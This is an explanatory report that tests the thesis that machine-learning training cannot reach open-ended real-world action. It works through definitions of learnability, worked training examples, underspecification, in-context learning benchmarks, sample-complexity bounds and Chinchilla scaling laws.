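# What machine-learning training needs, and whether it can reach open-ended action in the world

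## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by processing data, without a person writing out the rules. The usual formal definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns from experience E, with respect to some class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E (Imperial College London, *Definitions of Machine Learning*). For a spam filter, T is sorting mail, P is the share of messages sorted correctly, and E is messages that users have already marked as spam or not.

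The method spread quickly in the 2010s, partly because it works on tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as recognising faces and understanding speech. Programmers had no rules to write down for these tasks, but a learning program can pick up the regularities from examples. It still needs those examples and some measure of success. Several researchers therefore concluded that training succeeds only where people can define the inputs, outputs and goals precisely and can supply plenty of data. They held that open-ended action in the real world is out of reach, because nobody can list in advance the situations that will come up or the right response to each. In this report, "the claim" refers to this thesis.

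### Eight criteria for a learnable task

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, gave the claim its clearest published form. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist, and his co-author is the Mitchell of the definition above. They were writing in *Science* about which kinds of work the technology would change, and they stated that anyone who wants to apply a learning algorithm "must fully specify the task, performance metric, and training experience". The task is usually a function from one sort of thing to another, such as from a patient's health record to a diagnosis, or from a car's sensor readings to the next steering command. The experience is usually a collection of pairs, such as records with the correct diagnosis attached. They then listed eight marks of a task that suits machine learning:

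1. It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as photographs of dogs into names of breeds.
2. Large digital data sets of such pairs exist, or people can create them.
3. It gives clear feedback, and people can state its goals and how to measure them.
4. It does not call for long reasoning that draws on common sense or wide background knowledge.
5. Nobody needs a detailed account of how the program reached its decision.
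6. Users can live with some errors and do not need a provably correct answer.
7. The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
8. It needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The claim depends on four of these, all of them conditions on training itself: defined inputs and outputs, large data sets, clear feedback, and a stable phenomenon. Explanation and tolerance for error have more to do with whether anyone would want to use the finished program. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell attribute the trouble with dexterity mainly to the state of robot hardware.

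Two of the four conditions, clear feedback and stability, are less strict than they look. Clear feedback requires people to specify the goal, but not the way to reach it. Engineers can state the weight, strength and cooling rate they want from a heat exchanger and leave the shape to the software, if a simulator can evaluate each design. Stability is relative, so a task can change a good deal and still be learnable if new data arrive quickly enough. Spammers change their tricks all the time, and filters keep up because new mail to train on arrives faster than the spam changes.

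Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected learning programs to do well at games that demand quick reactions, and less well where the best move depends on distant events and on knowledge of the world. Their entry on long reasoning notes an exception for Go and chess, which demand long planning but which programs had already mastered. Their explanation was that a computer can simulate these games quickly and with perfect accuracy, so a program can generate millions of correctly labelled examples for itself. Most real-world domains have no such simulator. If they were right, the lack of anywhere to practise held machine learning back in 2017 more than the difficulty of the problem did, at least in some cases.

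They also qualified the whole list with the words "at least when using the currently dominant ML paradigm". By that paradigm they meant supervised learning, which fits a model to examples of correct answers, and they expected other approaches to suit other tasks. Their list described the methods of 2017, which is a much weaker claim than the one others have based on it.

In a follow-up, *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) expanded the list of criteria to 23 statements and had online workers rate 2,069 work activities against them on a five-point scale. Occupation scores clustered around the middle, with a mean of 3.47, and ranged from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges and mechanical drafters. The researchers did not train a system on any of these activities, so the study applies the criteria without testing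 them. They also said that they were considering the near term and that the list would need updating as the technology advanced.

### Other versions of the claim

The idea that learning programs handle only simple outputs comes from a separate source, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). Andrew Ng, who then led the artificial intelligence team at the Chinese company Baidu, told business readers that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software takes an input A and quickly produces "some simple response (B)". His rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, a machine can probably do it now or soon. He wrote that such software needs a lot of data, up to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures for a photo tagger and tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for speech recognition.

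Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the field, used these limits to argue against the whole approach. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that a well-known image recogniser had learned from roughly a million examples in about a thousand categories, which he considered a very finite world. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) argued that such systems are powerful in games but had not proved adequate in the open-ended, changing real world. His example of an open-ended problem was Apollo 13, where engineers had to improvise a fix for an air filter while the astronauts ran short of air. There are no earlier attempts at a one-off problem like this to learn from.

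He backed this with a small demonstration. A simple neural network is trained on a handful of four-digit binary numbers (0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100), each paired with itself as the correct output. Any person sees that the rule is to copy the input. The network learns the examples and copies 1110 correctly, but given 1111 it typically answers 1110, because the last digit was zero in every training example. This is a very simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The demonstration proves that a perfect record on the training examples doesn't determine how a network will behave on other inputs. It proves much less about a network trained on a vast and varied range of cases, since the failure depends on what the examples left out.

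*AI and Domain Knowledge* (Eldred, 2019), published by the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a research group, contains perhaps the tidiest version of the claim. Eldred held that machine learning works reliably only in domains that are "narrow" and "non-dynamic". A domain is narrow if training data can describe its possible inputs and outputs comprehensively, and non-dynamic if it does not often present the system with things it has not seen before. On these grounds, Eldred thought human-level machine intelligence was very remote, though he allowed that the paradigm might shift. He cited Go as a triumph of the technology, but it fits his definition of a narrow domain badly, because the board allows far more positions than any data set could contain.

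Brynjolfsson went further in his testimony to a committee of the US Congress than he had in *Science*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Brynjolfsson, 2019) said that machines had become superhuman at many tasks of turning inputs into outputs, but that people outperformed them at most other tasks and would "almost surely continue to do so for decades". Events can refute this forecast because it gives a time frame. Landgrebe and Smith, who in *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) listed the need for huge amounts of data and a stable environment among the technology's limits, have argued for impossibility.

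These statements all date from 2016 to early 2020. The view persisted for a while afterwards. In 2021 the panel of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, still counted supervised and reinforcement learning as "narrow AI", although it also saw important progress towards more general systems.

### How models learn

The claim is about training, and the word covers several procedures that make different demands.

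In supervised learning a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. Marcus's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its training data are images, each with a label: this one is a 2, that one a 3. The network guesses, the training program computes a number for how wrong the guess was (the loss), and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the network slightly so that the loss falls. Then the next batch of images comes. For a language model, where the input x is a prompt and the output y a written response, *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the quantity to be maximised as

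$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here D is the set of training pairs and π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct response. The logarithm is about −0.69 for a probability of 0.5, about −0.11 for 0.9, and zero for 1. Training raises the sum towards zero by making the supplied answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. DeepMind's system for Atari video games took in the pixels on the screen and put out joystick movements, and the reward came from the game. One complete attempt, from start to final reward, is an episode. For a language model the same paper gives the objective as

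$$\sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

D now contains only prompts. The model writes its own response y, and the reward R is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. E is the average over the responses the model might write. A model that solves a problem in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on it, and training is meant to raise that figure. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, but someone or something has to score the model's answers. Scoring is easiest on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result. Loss and reward are both forms of the training signal, the number used during training to indicate how good the model's output was.

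Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the opening "Two soldiers walked into a bar", OpenAI's early model GPT-2 could continue with the soldiers spending their money on drinks, because text about people entering bars tends to continue that way. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of errors in language models, classes this stage as unsupervised because the text carries no labels. Mathematically, though, it closely resembles supervised learning, with the text so far as the input and the token that came next as the correct output. Since the correct outputs are already in the text, no one has to pay for labelling.

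Post-training makes the result useful. Developers usually begin with supervised learning on demonstrations, such as a request to summarise a letter paired with a good summary by an expert. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own summaries and a reward favours the better ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two steps by the source of the material, which is an expert in the first and the model itself in the second. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that year's international safety report found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

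In-context learning involves no training in the sense used so far. The user puts instructions or a few examples into the prompt, and the model adapts its output to them while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. As a test case in 2018, Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. He observed that any person can use the word at once, and objected that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition. A user of a language model can put that definition in the prompt and ask whether a sister of fourteen counts.

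*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), published three months after Marcus's second paper, described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Until then, adapting a pretrained model to a new language task had taken thousands or tens of thousands of examples. GPT-3 was given its tasks purely as text, with at most a few demonstrations. On some tasks it matched or came close to specially trained systems, but it still struggled on other data sets. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes the irony that critics had used weakness at learning from few examples as evidence that human learning must work differently.

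### The argument in five lines

No single author above wrote the claim out as an argument. Assembled from their several versions, it runs as follows:

1. Training needs a precisely defined problem.
2. Training copes only with problems that have few possible inputs and outputs.
3. Training needs very large amounts of data.
4. None of these conditions holds in the open world.
5. So open-ended action in the world is out of reach of systems that people train in this way.

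The premises can fail separately, with different effects. Even if the second premise, which Go already puts in doubt, is false, the conclusion could still follow from the need for precise definition or the need for data. A defender of the claim needs only one requirement that is both genuine and unmet, so a critic has to show, for each requirement, either that training can do without it or that people can meet it for open-ended work, perhaps by building simulators or finding new ways to score results.

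A premise can also be true in one sense and false in another. "Training needs very large amounts of data" is true of GPT-3's pretraining, which required an enormous body of text, but the model could then do some new tasks from a handful of examples. The premise would rule out a problem like Apollo 13 only if it meant that every new task needs very large amounts of data, which is false of GPT-3.

The five lines also rest on an unstated assumption that a system in use can do only the kinds of things it encountered in training. Without it the conclusion does not follow, because developers might train a system on a well-defined problem and find that it can also handle ill-defined ones. Eldred comes nearest to stating this assumption when he writes that learning systems will not know what to do in situations they have never seen. In 2019 that was a fair summary of most of the evidence. In-context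 learning casts doubt on it, because predicting the next token is about as precisely defined as a task can be, yet users apply the resulting model to jobs that nobody specified during its training. How far this extends, from answering a question in text to acting for days in a changing environment, is an empirical question that a definition of learning cannot settle.

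## What it means for inputs and outputs to be precisely defined

The argument's opening premise is that training needs a precisely defined problem. In one sense this is a plain mathematical fact. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the standard statement of supervised learning. It involves a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and a family of functions from inputs to outputs, such as all the functions that a network of a certain shape can compute as its weights vary. Training looks for the function f with the smallest average loss ℓ, or risk:

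$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here X is an input, Y is its correct output, and P is the distribution that such pairs come from. Nobody can compute this average, because it runs over examples that nobody has collected. A training program works with the n examples it has and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Developers then check the result on further examples from the same source, which they kept out of training.

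### One step of training

A spam filter with two adjustable weights is enough to show the procedure. Its input x is the number of suspicious words in a message, and its output is the probability that the message is spam:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wx+b)}}$$

The label y is 1 for spam and 0 for a genuine message. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the filter assigns to the correct label. Suppose there are two training examples, a spam message with three suspicious words and a genuine message with one.

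The weights w and b start at zero, so the filter gives every message a probability of 0.5, and the loss on each is 0.693. The training program then computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. For this loss, calculus gives a slope of (p − y)x for w and p − y for b. The slope for w is (0.5 − 1) × 3 = −1.5 on the spam message and (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5 on the genuine one, an average of −0.5. The average is negative, so a larger w would lower the loss. With a step size of 1, the program subtracts −0.5 from w, raising it to 0.5. The slopes for b are −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel, so b stays at zero.

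The spam message now gets a spam probability of 0.82, and its loss drops to 0.20. The genuine message's spam probability also rises, to 0.62, which raises its loss to 0.97. But the average loss, which is all the procedure is designed to reduce, falls from 0.693 to 0.588. A further step lowers b to −0.22 and the average loss to 0.546. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step with billions of weights instead of two.

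Both slopes contain the term p − y, so without a label y they can't be computed, and training has no direction in which to move the weights. A count of mistakes wouldn't provide a useful slope either, because a very small change in w usually doesn't change the count. Reinforcement learning can still use a right-or-wrong reward, because the average reward over many attempts changes smoothly with the weights. So the premise is true to the extent that training needs a number to improve, and someone has to arrange where that number comes from.

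### Format, correct answer and task

"Precisely defined" can mean at least three things, and the claim does not distinguish between them. It can mean that the format is defined, so that every input and output is a string of numbers of a known kind, such as pixels, tokens or motor commands. It can mean that the correct answer to each input is defined. Or it can mean that the task is defined, so that people decided before training what the finished system would be for.

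Training requires inputs and outputs to have a format. According to a research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2018), people must be able to measure inputs and outputs "sufficiently well" for a machine to learn how one maps to the other. Anything that a camera, keyboard or sensor can record will usually meet this modest requirement.

Reliable answers are harder to obtain, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell named psychiatric diagnosis, hiring decisions and legal cases as examples. Inputs and outputs can be specified in all three, such as a health record and a diagnosis. But experts disagree about the right answer, or nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have done. A model trained on experts' decisions may inherit their mistakes. For skin cancer, a biopsy later shows whether a diagnosis was correct, and programs that learned from biopsy results have diagnosed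 images more accurately than doctors.

Reinforcement learning does not need correct answers, but it still needs a training signal. This raises the question of whether a system trained with a signal for one task can do only that task.

In *Unsupervised learning* (2019), the DeepMind researchers Graves and Clancy wrote that supervised and reinforcement learning both depend on signals that people design, so the trainers set "the limits of learning". Yet their own example, AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, learned more than the labels it was trained to attach to pictures. Its early layers came to respond to edges and textures and its later ones to wheels and dogs, and developers could reuse these layers for other jobs, such as recognising whole scenes. The reuse had limits, because a network that only has to output "dog" is liable to discard whatever the label doesn't depend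 on, including the background of the picture. Graves and Clancy concluded that the best way to learn something widely reusable was to predict the data itself, with no particular task in mind.

### Next-token prediction

Language models are the hard case for the premise, because their pretraining does exactly that. Its format is a fixed list of tokens. Its loss is as exact as the spam filter's. If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the loss on that token is 0.51. Over a text of T tokens the training program minimises

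$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token that came next.

The "correct answer" recorded in the training text may be only one of many reasonable ones. Many words could follow "The weather tomorrow will be", for example, but the text contains just one of them, so no model can bring the loss to zero on such sentences. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Training therefore fits a distribution over possible answers, even though each example supplies only one.

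Next-token prediction meets every part of Mitchell's definition, so a defender of the claim can fairly say that all this confirms the premise. But people specified only the training problem and left the purpose open, so training does not need a defined task in the third sense.

### Counting the inputs and outputs

We can use arithmetic to check the premise that training works only when there are few possible inputs and outputs. The table uses the example of a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-3's, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

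| System | One input | Possible inputs | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 784 pixels in 256 shades of grey | about 10^1,888 | 10 |
| Go program | 361 points, each empty, black or white | about 10^172, not all of them legal | at most 362 moves per turn, counting a pass |
| Atari player | one screen of 33,600 pixels in 128 colours | about 10^70,800 | 18 combinations of joystick and button |
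| Language model | 1,000 tokens | about 10^4,699 | 50,000 for one token; about 10^470 for an answer of 100 tokens |

The premise was never true for inputs. Even a digit classifier, the standard beginner's exercise, has more possible input images than any data set could cover. It works because nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, and the ones people write resemble each other.

The premise fits outputs better than inputs. The digit classifier, the Go program and the Atari player all choose from a short list of options, and Ng's "simple response" was a reasonable description of most systems in 2016. Language models don't fit it, because the number of possible answers is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the answer's length. With 10^470 possible answers, no program could score each one separately.

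It doesn't have to, because probability theory allows the answer to come in pieces:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probability of an answer y of L tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt x and the tokens before it. This factorization is exact for any distribution over answers. For a hundred-token answer, the model computes 50,000 scores per token, or five million in all. Training also benefits, because the loss becomes a sum over tokens and each token supplies its own correction.

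A network uses the same weights for every stretch of text, so it doesn't have to learn each step of an answer from scratch. Without this sharing, splitting up the answer would achieve little. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a program that kept a separate record for each would have no record to use for a new one. What a network learns about verbs, dates or closing brackets in one sentence is available in every other, and most new sentences rearrange familiar parts. Graves and Clancy describe programs that produce speech or handwriting piece by piece in the same way.

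Predicting one token at a time makes the space of outputs manageable for training, but it doesn't solve the search for the most likely complete answer. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss that answer. For example, if an answer can open with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), this method chooses A. If the most likely continuation after A has a probability of 0.4 and the most likely one after B has 0.9, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.36, so the method misses the more likely answer, which starts with B.

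Whether a program can learn a space depends much less on the size of the space than on its regularity and on having enough examples to reveal that regularity. A coin toss has only two outcomes, but no amount of training will enable a program to predict it.

### Tasks that nobody listed

A model that learned to predict text can be useful for other things partly because ordinary text contains a great many tasks. To predict the word after "the French for cheese is", a model needs the French word, and to predict the last line of a worked sum, it helps to be able to add. Reducing the loss over a sufficiently varied body of text therefore builds many abilities that nobody specified. The other reason, which Graves and Clancy give, is that a user who controls the prompt, the text that the model continues, can make the model turn one sequence into another, such as an English sentence into a French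 one.

In-context learning extends this by making the user's examples part of x, while the function π stays the same. Translation and question answering are common on the web, so GPT-3's results left it unclear whether a few demonstrations taught the model a task or only indicated which of its existing abilities the user wanted.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test designed to exclude the second possibility. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that was very unlikely to appear in pretraining data. Some invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, some altered real facts, and others used obscure or very recent sources. The documents come with 1,899 tasks. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so any success beyond that must come mostly from information in the prompt.

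Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 did best on tasks that required it to apply specialist knowledge from the document (25.3%) and worst on tasks that required it to find a regularity in data or work within a simulated setting (18.1%). All ten models date from 2025 and newer ones have since come out, so the absolute figures are probably out of date. However, newer models don't always do better on this test, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below its predecessor.

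Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 also did the grading. Two other models agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time. That rate is respectable, but it leaves some room for error because one wrong verdict can make a model fail a task.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the failures. In its run, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. With an independent 76% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, it would have completed about 1%, so the misses must be concentrated in some tasks. The paper calls most of the failures near misses, which seems generous, since only 281 of roughly 1,470 failed tasks fell short by a single requirement.

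Their account of those 281 is more persuasive. In three-quarters of them, the missed item was a local rule about what counts as a valid answer rather than a fact. In one example, a user supplies a long manual and asks the model to log anomalies in a stream of events. The manual requires an exact warning label whenever a reserved event number is missing, so a model that spots the gap but omits the label fails. Across the whole benchmark, 76.7% of such rules could not be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the document.

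The task's definition was nearly always in the document, but it was scattered and someone had to assemble it. Zhong and colleagues therefore told GPT-5.1 to list the rules its answer had to satisfy, write a draft, check it against the list and fix it. The lists covered 94.4% of the rules the graders used. The share of completed tasks rose to 28.1%, whereas the best of twelve existing methods, most of them for finding or checking information, had raised it by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.1 could thus assemble most of the definition itself, without someone doing so in advance, but it still broke at least one requirement in most tasks.

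### What a precise definition leaves open

Even a perfectly specified training problem can have many solutions that behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Suppose the spam filter also counts exclamation marks, and in every available message this count happens to equal the number of suspicious words. The loss then depends only on the sum of the two weights. A filter with weights of 0.5 for words and 0 for exclamation marks makes the same predictions on these messages as one with 0 and 0.5, and no test on similar messages can distinguish them. But if a fraudulent message has three suspicious words and no exclamation marks, then with b at zero the first filter gives it a spam probability of 0.82 and the second gives it 0.5. Training won't correct this difference, because both weights have the same slope at every step and the gap between them stays at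 its random starting value.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in full-sized systems. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that fixes the starting weights, and the models did equally well on held-out data. The researchers then ran stress tests, in which they tested the models on inputs that differed from the training data in a chosen way or came from particular subgroups. The models diverged on these tests in every application the researchers examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

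Underspecification is a different fault from a misleading data set, such as the one behind a skin-lesion classifier that D'Amour and colleagues cite. The classifier relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training images, so every model that minimised the loss well would tend to use it, and all would fail once the ink was absent. With underspecification, a sound solution exists and scores as well as the others, but the training procedure has no way to select it over them.

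These results support the claim, though on a slightly different point from the one its supporters made. The problems were precisely defined and had plenty of data, so learning was supposed to be reliable. But a defined loss guarantees little beyond average performance on more data of the same kind. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour that an application requires. Someone then has to define that behaviour, so testing requires some of the definition that training had avoided. Their models were also built for single purposes. A model trained on a wide range of text has met many more cases in which two cues point to different answers. This should rule out some of the bad solutions, but there is no general guarantee that it rules out the one that matters.

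Requests can also be underspecified, which is a separate problem that arises after training. *ToolGym* (2026), which describes a test environment for AI agents, asserts in its introduction that agents remain far from human performance in real applications, where requirements are often "underspecified or fuzzy". The work it cites in support dates from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), from Turing, a company that sells training environments, makes a more specific comparison. Turing built Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service in which an agent has more than 25 operations for listing calendars, creating events and changing permissions. A database query automatically checks the outcome, such as whether Alice can now edit Bob's project calendar.

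Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request contained the calendar's exact identifier, and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. With ordinary-language descriptions, some agents took the first calendar that seemed to match and others made up an identifier. In 51% of the 500 failed operations that Turing sorted by cause, the agent had chosen the right operation but filled in its details wrongly, and in 23% it had chosen the wrong operation. These are the builder's own figures, given without the names of the models or the number of runs, so they suggest only that the gap is large.

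The two kinds of request shared the same format, operations and standard of success. The vaguer kind left out only which calendar "Bob's project calendar" referred to, and an agent could look that up. Omitting that detail cut the success rate by more than half. This is strong evidence that imprecision makes agents fail more often, but little evidence that they can't handle imprecise requests, since they still completed two in five.

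Developers of such environments still start from definitions. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), from the maintainers of the open-source framework that Calendar Gym uses, advises settling which actions are valid, what the agent can see and what counts as completion before choosing a reward. Developers can still train an agent on deliberately vague instructions, as long as they know exactly what result they want. For example, the query that checks Alice's permissions works equally well whether the instruction names the calendar or only describes it.

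## Why training takes so much data

Even a precisely defined problem can't be learned in practice if training would take more examples than anyone can collect. This worry underlies the claim's third premise, that training needs very large amounts of data. A method's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, and we can calculate it in simple cases.

### Counting the candidate rules

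Suppose a learning program has a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and it picks any rule that fits every example so far. We want the chosen rule to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, and we accept a probability δ that an unlucky set of examples spoils the result. Then it is enough to have m examples, where

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

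The proof starts with a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. Such a rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). At most |H| rules are that bad, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Suppose a program must learn a rule that accepts or rejects completed forms, each with the same 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20 ways to fill in the form, or about a million. If the rule could be anything, the verdict on one completed form gives no information about any other, so the program can only guess at the ones it hasn't seen, and it will get half of them right. If all completed forms are equally likely, it must therefore see about 98% of them before its error rate falls to 1%. With 30 questions,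 it must see the same share of about a billion.

Now suppose we know that the rule is a simple conjunction, such as "accept if question 3 is yes and question 8 is no". For each question, the rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, so n questions allow 3^n rules. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives about 2,660 examples for 20 questions and 3,760 for 30. Ten extra questions multiply the number of possible forms by about a thousand but add only about 1,100 examples. A lack of known structure therefore increases the data needed much more than a large number of inputs does.

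If the program isn't certain of the structure, it can give every rule h a weight p(h) in advance, with the weights adding up to one, and choose the heaviest rule that fits. Statisticians call these weights a prior. The same proof works if ln|H| is replaced with ln(1/p(h)), where h is the correct rule. If conjunctions share half of the total weight equally and all other rules share the rest, learning a conjunction of 20 questions takes only 69 more examples than before. A prior that favors the correct rule can replace an enormous amount of data, but if it gives that rule too little weight, the program may need more examples than it can get.

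The bound assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, so it does not cover distribution shift. It also assumes that some rule gets every case right. With noisy answers, a related formula requires about 136,000 examples to measure the error rate of every 20-question conjunction to within one percentage point.

Counting the possible settings of a large network's weights is nearly useless for predicting how much data the network needs. If each weight takes 16 bits of storage, the count implies that 1% error requires roughly 1,100 examples per weight, but language models often train on about 20 tokens per weight. Evidently training favours some settings heavily over others, but nobody can write that preference down as a probability p(h) for each setting h. Researchers therefore measure data needs by experiment.

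### Scaling laws

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known measurements in 2022. They trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built according to its findings.

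Training takes so much data because the exponents are small. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much text, where β is the data exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.285, so each halving takes about 11 times as much text.

The DeepMind team's constants later needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI read the data points off a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. The old constants implied that the best use of a computing budget was about 70 tokens per weight, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants are consistent with 20. They also raise β to 0.366, so halving the data term takes about 7 times as much text.

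*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per weight gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times will prefer a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, and will train it on more text to make up for its size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had only one or two. So the huge corpora of recent years are partly a way to save money on running models, and they exceed the minimum that the method needs.

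The formula also allows us to work out how much data a larger model would save. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, a slight increase in N paid for by a slight cut in D leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data D′, for which B/D′^β equals that total. Solving for the saving gives

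$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The factor is about 8.5 with the original constants and about 7.1 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues, so the correction makes little difference. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how far mistakes in counting weights could distort such results. Three plausible ways of counting differed by up to 15%, but the fitted constants and the ratio of 20 stayed almost the same. The researchers then added to or subtracted from each model's count by up to 40 million weights, nearly as many as the smallest model has, and α ranged from 0.2 to 0.48. If β stays at 0.366, the saving at those extremes is about 5 and 17.

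A more serious doubt concerns the infinite model itself. In practice an oversized network overfits: it learns accidental details of its training examples, and its loss on new ones rises. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose one that does:

$$L = E + (L_0-E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = c\,N^{\gamma}D^{-\delta} + a\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta}$$

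L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, D is now the number of distinct examples, and T is the total number of examples the model sees, including repeats. The first term of h grows with the size of the model, so each fixed data set has a best model size, and adding weights beyond it makes the model worse. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the best size for 60,000 images was around 250,000 weights. The formula predicted held-out results better than five rival formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons.

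Kim and colleagues saw the same overfitting in language models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They got round this by raising weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Each increase in size then improved the results, up to 1.4 billion weights, the largest size they tried.

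The two results are compatible because Bryant and Liu's constants hold only for a fixed training recipe, and Kim and colleagues changed the recipe as the models grew. The idea that increasing model size keeps helping without limit is still an extrapolation from four sizes.

By that extrapolation, the better settings would let a model match the usual recipe with 2.29 times less text. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised the estimate to 5.17 times, and an actual ensemble of five models achieved 3.75 times. These savings in text require more computing power.

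### Comparing people with language models

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that something is wrong with machine learning's use of data by comparing models with people. He estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which fits only the top of his range. The largest open models with published figures used between 15 and 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times his figure for a person. He makes similar comparisons for learning to drive and to operate robots.

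Critics have several objections, and a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong covers most of them in detail. One is that evolution has already pretrained the human brain. A newborn's brain comes from hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a language model starts from random numbers.

Patel replies that the genome is too small. By his count it holds about three gigabytes, 1 to 2% of which codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and training signals, and that the learning itself happens within each lifetime.

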